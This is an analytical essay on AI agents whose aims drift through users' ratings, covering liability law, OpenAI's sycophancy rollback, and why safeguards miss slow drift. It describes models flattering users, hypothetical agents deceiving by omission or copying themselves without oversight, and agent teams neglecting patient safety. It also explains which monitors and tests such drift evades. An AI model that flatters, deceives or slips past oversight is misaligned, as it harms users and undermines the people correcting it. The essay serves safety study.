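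If the shop had launched Scout in spring 2026, the EU's 1985 directive would normally apply, which is less clear on whether software is a product. But under the preamble to the EU's new rules, an AI system that continuous learning has substantially modified counts as entering the market at the time of the change, so Scout could come under those rules without a relaunch. To count as substantial, the change must create or increase a risk and alter the product in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, unless product safety law sets another test.

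### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies but does not itself give Nadia a right to compensation. A breach of those duties could still help her claim, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.

One of these requirements is about feedback loops. According to *Article 15*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must design them to minimise the risk that biased outputs will feed back into the data the systems later work from. Scout has such a loop, because the more risky bargains it buys, the more of the next week's ratings are about risky bargains. But a preference that affects all customers alike may not count as bias.

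The same article requires protection against data poisoning by "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't fit either, since the shop invited its customers to rate their purchases. Scout fits better under a more general duty, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people.

But Scout probably isn't a high-risk system. The Act's list of sensitive uses covers eight areas, including education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not ordinary shopping. The European Commission confirms that the Act applies to AI agents, but it cites an estimate from when it drafted the law that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

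Even for high-risk systems, these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. With some exceptions for public bodies, a system on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether a year of retraining counts as a change of design.

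The Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as using a system in a way that doesn't accord with its intended purpose but that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. This definition is wider than the usual sense of misuse because it doesn't require bad intent. It still doesn't describe Scout's customers, who bought things and gave honest ratings as the shop intended.

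The ban on manipulation is more promising, because it has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Financial harm counts, and the ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the effect.

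Scout's habit of leaving out drawbacks might qualify as deception, but the threshold is high. The Commission's guidelines also make an exception for incidental results if the company took appropriate precautions. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people would be relevant if Scout had learned to push trainers mainly on customers in financial trouble. The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

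### Negligence and product liability in the United States

If Nadia and the shop were in the United States, most of the relevant law would be state law. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the shop failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm. She could point out that the shop trained Scout on ratings that customers gave before faults had time to appear, and that it never checked for certificates. If the shop had taken reasonable care, it would not be liable for negligence, whereas in the EU it could still be liable.

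The raters would face little risk of liability, because a customer who gives a cheap kettle five stars can't foresee that this will contribute to a fire in someone else's home. Negligence law also generally excludes purely financial losses, so Nadia would need another basis for a claim about the trainers, such as misrepresentation or consumer protection law.

If Scout were a human employee, the shop would usually be liable for careless sales made in the course of the job. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) also cites the rule that a principal is liable for its own negligence in selecting, supervising or controlling an agent. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, so a court could apply the rule to software only by analogy. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused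 the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took care or that someone else was at fault.

Product liability could spare Nadia some of the work of proving carelessness, but she would first have to convince the court that Scout is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot he had been talking to. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, but the distinction would favour Nadia because her complaint is about how the shop trained Scout.

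Under American product liability law, a plaintiff usually has to show that the product was defective when it was sold, so she would probably argue that each weekly version was a new product. In many states she would also have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one with a rule against buying uncertified batteries.

US law differs most from EU law when some of the raters meant harm. Suppose Nadia's losses come to $100,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the shop and 40% to scooter sellers who rigged the ratings and have disappeared. In some states the shop would pay only its own share, $60,000, while in others it would have to pay the full $100,000. Honest raters would not reduce her compensation under either rule, because people who did nothing wrong have no share of the fault.

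### Identifying the agent

All of this assumes that Nadia knows which agent bought the scooter. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in which nobody knows. A man accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

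Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity tells agents with stable, coherent goals apart, so that the law can penalise an agent directly when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm.

One proposal is to create a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate, which would make them traceable to the owners.

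The argument for thick identity relies on AI systems needing money and computing power to achieve their goals. The systems in charge of an A-corp would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste its resources. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money. The surviving A-corps would behave like single agents and take precautions, because paying damages would leave them less to spend on their goals.

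Thin identity would not help Nadia much, because the shop's records already show that Scout placed the order. Thin identity would help more if Scout had passed the job to agents from several other companies, each trained on its own customers' ratings.

Thick identity seems poorly suited to an agent that a crowd steers. The threat of damages works only if the agent's goals are stable enough for it to respond to the threat, but the shop changes Scout's preferences every week. Scout could learn to favour risky bargains even as lawsuits drained its A-corp's funds. Bankruptcy would eventually stop it, but only after more customers had been hurt. The shop can change the training at once, so it makes more sense to put the legal pressure on the shop. Arbel and colleagues accept that owners could be responsible for harms they could reasonably have averted. Without that responsibility, Nadia might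 be able to sue only an A-corp with no money.

### Whether the law has a gap

Nadia doesn't have to find out whose ratings taught Scout to choose her scooter. Under the Directive, she has to prove that Scout was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the shop to disclose what it knows. If the shop refuses, the court must presume that Scout was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because machine learning is complex, she only has to show that Scout was likely defective and that the defect likely caused the damage. The shop can then try to rebut the presumption.

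An expert could test the causal link by giving Nadia's request to old and new versions of Scout. Suppose that January's version buys an uncertified scooter in 50 of 1,000 runs and November's does so in 400. If retraining only added such purchases, the chance that it was responsible for hers is:

(400 − 50) / 400 = 87.5%

American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A claim that retraining caused the harm would meet this standard if retraining had more than doubled the rate of such harm. Measuring that increase requires the shop to have kept the agent's old versions, and it is unclear whether a court could make the shop run them.

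In the EU, the main difficulty in claims for physical injury and damage to private property is therefore proof, which the Directive makes easier. In the United States, Nadia faces more uncertainty about which rules apply, but the operator is still the obvious defendant. So the fourth premise looks weak on legal grounds for a company like this one.

The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, however an agent acquired its aims. Nadia would have the same trouble recovering her €4,000 under it if an engineer had deliberately programmed Scout to push trainers. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If Scout were a hobbyist's free project that had learned from its users' ratings, Nadia would probably have to prove that the hobbyist had been careless.

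## Why testing and monitoring miss it

The fifth premise is that today's testing and monitoring are unlikely to catch an agent like Scout or Riverwatch before it does damage. The best-documented case of testing missing a problem is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-4o was a chatbot model, not an agent, but OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings, put it through several kinds of checks, and later explained what they had missed.

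### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI had prepared several changes to GPT-4o to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each change looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

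Together, the changes produced a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had weakened the model's main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. User ratings probably made the behaviour worse, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

The model had passed most of its checks. It did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered "direct harms performed by a malicious user", along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Some of the expert testers who talked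 to the model at length said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the update because users had responded well.

Accounts of the testers' warning differ. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. That version had won the A/B test because its users came back more often. If The Decoder's account is right, OpenAI's checks detected the problem, and the company overruled the people who found it.

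OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to roll the release back.

Two features of this episode would also matter for an agent that a crowd steers. First, the tests that could block the release mainly checked for deliberate harm, but the users who pressed thumbs-up intended none. Second, the A/B test relied on the same crowd whose approval had helped to cause the problem. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, so the test was likely to show that users liked its answers, whether or not those answers were good for them.

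OpenAI's monitoring after the release worked fairly quickly, which counts against the fifth premise. But the change was large and sudden. A slower one might have gone unnoticed, and there is some evidence that one did. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, a month before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them better than any person had. The emails read as praise, but The Decoder reports that the chatbot had been confirming people's delusions. The version that OpenAI restored in April may therefore have had a milder form of the same fault.

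### What each safeguard inspects

The GPT-4o update got past tests, including an A/B test, and expert review. Most other safeguards examine one version, message, account or action at a time, and crowd steering can leave each of these looking normal.

| Safeguard | What it inspects | Why crowd steering can pass it | When it would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | A version's answers to prepared prompts | The crowd acts after the release, or no prompt covers the habit it taught | The habit is already present and someone has written a test for it |
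| A/B tests | Users' reactions to two versions | Users like the change that harms them | Users notice the change and dislike it |
| Filters on single messages | One post or reply | Each message is acceptable | One message is plainly harmful |
| Detection of abusive accounts | Fake, duplicate or coordinated accounts | The accounts belong to real people acting separately | A few people supply much of the feedback |
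| Human approval of actions | One proposed action | Each action is reasonable | The harm comes in one step, such as a payment |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone notices and reports | People are pleased, or can't see the harm | The people harmed can tell what caused it |
| Rollback | Nothing, since it only restores an older version | After a slow drift, no older version is clearly sound | The change is sudden and recent |

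Tests before release are often too short. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user put pressure on the model over five messages. In 94% of the cases of sycophancy, the model gave way only after its first reply, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed them. A crowd can put pressure on an agent for months rather than for five messages.

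Developers can make tests more realistic by using real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model replace the last answer with its own, and used software to label the results. This can catch faults in situations that test writers wouldn't think of. But the older model had written all the earlier answers, so the check can't show where the new one would have led the conversation.

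A/B tests can catch faults caused by a crowd's feedback if the crowd dislikes the result. Nie and colleagues, for example, used two reward models to compare the twelfth version of Meta's character model with the previous one. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version higher 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The new version also used far more emojis. When Meta tested it on real users, engagement fell by 2.9%. If users had loved the emojis, the same test would have shown an improvement.

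Filters that check one message at a time have trouble detecting harmful intent even from a single user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that in some of the riskiest conversations no single message reveals what the user intends, so OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This helps when a harmful intention emerges gradually, but Riverwatch's followers have no such intention, and the harmful pattern is in the agent's actions.

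Asking a person to approve actions works best when one action would do the damage. OpenAI tested its agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that told them when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But Nadia would probably have approved the scooter, because Scout didn't mention the missing certificate. An editor would also approve each of Riverwatch's visits to a water station. If Riverwatch made 60% of its checks at the 10% of stations that tend to give bad readings, the editor would need a summary of a month's visits to see the problem.

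Incident reports depend on people recognising that something has gone wrong. The families who stopped drinking their tap water don't know that it was safe, so they may well thank Riverwatch for the warning instead of reporting it.

Rollback worked for OpenAI because it had a recent version it trusted more. Rollback is harder once people grow attached to the behaviour the operator wants to remove. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune estimated at 100,000 people. Many objected that its successor was colder. OpenAI could do without them, but a small news company might not be able to ignore followers who came for the alarming posts.

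### Limiting what the crowd can teach

An operator could limit how much any group of users influences training, since a group can gain influence by accident. Meta found that training on the conversations with the lowest reward scores would over-represent romance and role-play fourfold, because these conversations tend to be long and long conversations score lower whatever their quality. Nie and colleagues instead chose prompts for which the model's possible answers differed most in score. A simple limit on each kind of conversation would also have exposed the imbalance.

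Such limits would do little for Riverwatch, because nearly all its followers lean the same way. They would also not stop an agent from targeting vulnerable people, since approval from 2% of users can be enough to teach it to do so. To apply them, the operator has to know who belongs to which group, and the limits can silence people with a great deal at stake, such as the students who need to hear about Pell Grants.

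A cap on the weight of approval is more promising, because it limits even a preference that everyone shares. After its twelfth version failed, Meta decided that its reward model should prefer a new version to the old one less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. A higher figure suggests that the new version is exploiting the reward model's errors. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. Meta based the limit on its experience with successful and failed versions, but it judged success by engagement. The evidence therefore shows that a cap can stop a model from putting users off, but not whether it can stop a model from pleasing them in harmful ways.

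A cap also doesn't stop the messages in an agent's context from influencing it. In another of Meta's experiments, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so the reward could no longer favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Riverwatch could similarly pick up a worried tone from its followers' replies, even if the company gave their likes no weight.

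An operator could also wait before training on feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) shows how badly training on it quickly can go. A small model worked as a shopping assistant for simulated customers and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to please them. In one case, a customer wanted loafers for under $60 and the model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the software that judged customers' reactions recorded a success.

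In three of five runs, one to three such misreadings on the first night were enough to ruin the model. Its score on a daily exam fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. The other two runs ended at 55 and 57, and runs that used the true outcomes averaged 62. Before training began, someone could have checked whether the customer had any shoes. For an agent like Scout, a useful check would have to wait longer, perhaps until the batteries had been through a few months of charging.

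Waiting longer for ratings makes a product improve more slowly. Meta trained one copy of a model on prompts from conversations with its latest version and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. The copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement. This is only a rough guide to how much waiting slows improvement, because Meta varied the age of the conversations and not the delay before a rating, but it suggests why companies prefer to learn quickly.

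### Measuring drift from a fixed point

Suppose Riverwatch's company gives every new version the same 1,000 sets of water readings and counts how often that version leaves out a clean repeat test. The first version does so 10% of the time, and each update adds 0.3 percentage points. Two such measurements typically differ by about 1.3 points by chance, so comparing each version with the previous one shows nothing unusual. After 20 updates the rate is 16%. That is 6 points above the first version's rate, about four times the difference chance would typically produce. If the company updated its agent every five hours, as Cursor can, the 20 updates would take about four days.

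A fixed reference test is therefore an easy way to catch slow drift, as long as the operator keeps comparing new versions with the original. In *Learning through Discernment*, the daily exam showed the collapse right after the first night, so an operator could have discarded that night's training. Changes in the agent's memory don't create a new version to test, so the operator would also have to repeat the test on a schedule with the agent's current notes loaded.

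It is hard to know what to test, because the company has to suspect that Riverwatch might leave out clean results before it can count the omissions. It also has to keep the test out of training. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy their automated judge would learn the judge's reading of the rules and drift away from the behaviour the rules are meant to describe.

A change can also improve a model's score on a narrow test while introducing a new fault. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but the share of conversations in which it ignored or misrepresented what the user had told it about their feelings or circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown the improvement and missed the new fault. A prompt that also asked for warmth cut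 sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models they tried and made none of them colder, but they had tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Records that link feedback to later changes could help an operator find faults it hadn't thought to test for. Meta compares how often features such as emojis or stock phrases appear in answers people prefer and in those they reject, and checks whether the features become more common after each stage of training. If Riverwatch's company did this, it might notice that posts mentioning children made up a fifth of all posts but half of the rewarded ones. Someone still has to choose the features, and the company has to store a lot of data about what its users liked.

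These records would also show which changes went into an update. OpenAI could say only that each of its changes to GPT-4o "may have played a part". Testing the changes separately had not been enough, because the fault seems to have come from their combination. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since each added change doubles the number of versions to test.

### Someone who can stop a release

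OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update but couldn't stop it. Teams of AI agents provide the closest experimental evidence on whether giving one named person that power would help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, which raised the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide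 which goal mattered more.

Teams tended to sacrifice the patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than 5 for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it once they noticed. Across all five models, the detection rate was on average 24 points higher for single agents, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

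Obvious remedies such as a group chat, mutual review and even safety-focused reviews did not reliably close the gap. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety, or having the coders report their concerns to the manager, didn't help much. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better but unevenly. The only reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document that the manager wrote at the start, setting out what the whole system had to achieve.

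In a second task, which was closer to crowd steering, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation. The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points, and a lead with a document nearly closed them for every model except Opus 4.6.

The comparison with OpenAI is partly valid. OpenAI also divided its review work, and it missed sycophancy because researchers were studying related problems but no release test covered them. Its testers raised concerns much as the coders in the experiments reported theirs to a manager, an arrangement that was unreliable there too. A lead with a written standard might have treated the testers' "slightly off" as a reason to delay the release.

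But the agents had no careers or sales targets, whereas a human lead may give in to pressure for growth. The lead agent could also repair the program, which is a wider power than a veto. All the models came from Anthropic. Most importantly, anyone who ran the sepsis program on the data could see the missed patients, but a lead at Riverwatch's company would see popular posts and satisfied followers. Without a reference test or a monthly summary, that lead would have nothing to act on. A lead who can stop a release because of an impression will sometimes stop a good one, and nobody can personally review a new version every five hours. For fast updates, the lead would have to set a limit in advance and let the software halt the release when a test result crosses it.

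### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B tests looked good. This addresses the mistaken decision to launch in April 2025.

OpenAI also changed the training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward to discourage flattery. On a fixed test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. These are large improvements, though OpenAI was measuring a fault that it had just trained the model to avoid. The GPT-4o score also shows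 that plenty of sycophancy remained after the rollback.

Users soon complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, so OpenAI made it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to its announcement, which a user quotes in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The company was again changing its model to suit the crowd, but this time it had a test for that risk. In October 2025 it released another update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, which it says reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

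Evidence from outside the company is less encouraging about the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more reasons for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83 between generations 2.0 and 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Neither result shows that users' ratings caused the sycophancy.

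In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the scenarios, the second-lowest rate of the eight models. Five of the others were sycophantic in roughly half or more. The researchers had selected difficult scenarios, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. They didn't test GPT-4o, so we can't tell from their results how much OpenAI's models have improved since that model.

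OpenAI has therefore probably reduced the fault it learned about in 2025, but it is less clear whether it would catch a different one. It now monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools, which is a real advance in monitoring agents. But the faults OpenAI describes from a simulation of its staff's coding tasks were agents using privileged access without clear approval or giving automated processes more permissions than they needed. Riverwatch stays within its permissions when it keeps returning to the worst water station, so monitoring for those faults might miss it.

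## Where it falls in frameworks for AI risk, and how severe it could become

A company can monitor only for risks that someone has thought to list, so the fifth premise also covers the classifications researchers use to sort AI risks and the frameworks companies use to decide when to test a model or hold it back. Most classifications have a place for an agent like Riverwatch, but most frameworks don't, because they deal with severe harm. It therefore matters whether crowd steering could ever cause harm that severe.

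### Accident, misalignment or structure

Early discussions of AI risk usually divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as people using AI "in an unethical manner" and accidents as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". They add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation people are in, so that even careful and well-meaning people may end up doing harm. They consider a danger's causes structural if the danger would stay about the same even if one party changed its behaviour.

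Riverwatch is an accident rather than a structural risk, because the company can end the harm alone by no longer training on likes. The case looks structural only if we consider the followers, since losing any one of them makes no difference. It would become structural if rival news agents all learned from their readers' attention, because no single company could then fix the problem.

An accident can also have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors.

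The choice of word also affects whom people blame. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter suggests that negligence falls between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas calling a problem "structural" implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. If Shah is right, calling Riverwatch a structural problem would understate the company's responsibility.

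*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they intended it. Its first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm for which "no one in particular is primarily responsible". One example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Harm from crowd-steered agents seems to fit this type.

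But Critch and Russell put their most similar example in a different category, impacts that are "worse than expected", because one company built the system and meant well. In this invented story, a technology company's email assistant suggests replies and privately explains each one to the user. It learns from whether people send its suggestions, and they send more of them when the explanation makes them slightly nervous, for instance by pointing out how a friend might take offence. Over several years, the assistant teaches a large part of the population to keep secrets and fear offending one another.

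In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a company's automated A/B tests reward it for making users create problems for each other. Employees complain, but the company is making too much money to change course. They classify this as "willful indifference", and Riverwatch's company would move into the same category if it noticed the drift and carried on. Critch and Russell are less sure about Tay, which they place under worse-than-expected impacts or perhaps criminal use. Their uncertainty is reasonable, because many of Tay's users were trying to corrupt it.

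Google DeepMind's researchers use four categories. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define them as follows:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment: the system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm through a short series of outputs without knowing that it will.
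- Structural risks: harm from interactions among many people, organisations or systems that no change to a single person or system would have prevented.

"Knowingly" is used unusually broadly here, to cover any reason for the harm that someone could in principle find inside the model or its training, even if the model couldn't put that reason into words. Sycophancy counts as misalignment because one possible cause is that raters rewarded answers they agreed with. Riverwatch's training on likes has the same kind of fault, so misalignment is the category that fits it best.

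Riverwatch doesn't fit the definition of misalignment perfectly. The definition refers to the developer's intentions, but the developer of Riverwatch's underlying model probably had none about nitrate. The news company was the one that wanted residents to be well informed. Shah and colleagues also treat misalignment as a property of the model, which an examiner can assess without studying how people use it. If Riverwatch had picked up its aim through its notes, an examiner would find the aim only by loading the notes with the model. And if the agent had no way of knowing that families were giving up safe water, that part of the harm looks more like a mistake, except that it came from months of posts instead of a short series of outputs.

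Shah and colleagues leave "goal drift" to future work. They list training after deployment among the techniques for making a model behave well in unfamiliar situations. Developers can use such training to correct known failures, but it is also how Riverwatch's followers changed its weights. One safety design they suggest has an agent pause when a user's feedback is unexpectedly negative, but Riverwatch would never pause under this design because its feedback kept improving.

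The fourth classification covers groups of AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways such groups can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. One of the seven factors it lists as possible causes is selection pressures, meaning that "training and selection by those deploying and using AI agents" can produce undesirable behaviour. This factor describes Riverwatch well, but the paper excludes any risk that could arise in much the same way with only one AI system, and Riverwatch is one system with 40,000 human followers. Moltbook falls within the paper's scope because its crowd consists of agents.

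### Whose values count

Calling an agent misaligned requires saying what it should have been aligned with. In Riverwatch's case, the company wanted informed residents, the followers rewarded worrying posts, and most of the people who drink the water never reacted to a post.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a measure that depends on which people and AI systems one counts. It is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population have incompatible goals. If there are only two goals, which conflict completely, and a members hold one while b hold the other, the formula is:

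misalignment = 2ab / (n(n − 1)), where n = a + b

Suppose 100 people regularly react to Riverwatch's posts, and 60 want alarming posts while 40 want calm ones. Their misalignment is 2 × 60 × 40 / (100 × 99), or about 0.48. The highest possible score for 100 people with two goals is about 0.51, when they are evenly split. Adding Riverwatch as the 101st member changes the score by only about 0.002, whichever side it takes, so the score shows how divided a crowd is but barely reflects whether an agent serves it.

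If Riverwatch pursues alarm, its goal conflicts with those of 40 of the 100 people who react. Now suppose that another 900 people drink the same water and would all prefer calm posts, but never press a button. The agent's goal then conflicts with those of 940 people out of 1,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. Training on reactions counts only the people who react, who can be a very small group. In Meta's experiment, users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand.

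An agent can also change the values by which people judge it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift". After months of frightening posts, some of Riverwatch's followers might sincerely want more warnings than they did in spring. If the company surveyed them in autumn, they would approve of the agent.

Großmann argues that people should judge alignment against a target they set in advance, because otherwise they can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. This standard works well for Riverwatch. Before it trained the agent on likes, the company already wanted residents to be well informed, so the agent failed by the company's own standard however popular it became. A company that had never written down its agent's purpose would find it harder to show that anything had gone wrong.

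Fixing an agent's target doesn't settle who should choose it. Großmann discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process, instead of looking for one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible, but points out that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. For a local news agent, a modest version might be enough. The company could ask a random sample of residents, advised by water engineers, what the posts should achieve. The residents wouldn't agree on everything, and their votes on separate questions could still add up to a bad result, but the most active followers would no longer decide for everyone else.

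### What the companies' frameworks would catch

Companies act on risks mainly through their safety frameworks. Each framework could catch a slow change in an agent's aims caused by user feedback by requiring a new test, setting a threshold that the change would cross, or making a named person or body responsible for it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also covered persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A critical blog post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the old persuasion threshold, which required a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and Riverwatch would have fallen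 far short of it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". A drift in an agent's aims over several months is not instantaneous, and the company can usually correct it once someone notices. This criterion is sensible for deciding what to prepare for in advance, but it almost rules out crowd steering by definition. The framework's criteria may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it as its models approached or reached the critical levels.

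The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The entry on manipulation is the most relevant, but it has no severity levels yet. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It defines manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". People plan the examples it gives, influence operations and election interference, whereas Riverwatch distorts behaviour without anyone having planned it.

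Loss of control fits no better, because Riverwatch's company can retrain the agent or shut it down at any time. OpenAI's levels for this risk also describe what a model can do, such as completing long tasks alone or evading monitoring, so a crowd could give a model a harmful aim without raising its level.

The framework's definition of severe harm includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The families in the Riverwatch example wasted $20,000 on bottled water. It would take 50,000 such cases to reach $1 billion, and they would probably not count as a single incident. OpenAI uses feedback from users to detect incidents, but Riverwatch's followers are satisfied and see nothing to report.

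Some of OpenAI's newer plans come closer. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. If OpenAI applies this to training on users' ratings, someone will have to argue in advance that the ratings are safe to use. The company was still writing the rules at that point.

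OpenAI has also begun to publish reports of unexpected model behaviour that falls short of a catastrophe. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports covering the previous six months. Such a report could include a habit that a crowd had taught a model, but only after someone had found it. The monitoring described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has several layers, from probes of a model's internal activity to human investigators. Most of the results OpenAI reports from it concern the company's internal traffic, whereas a crowd's influence would show up first in the traffic of ordinary users.

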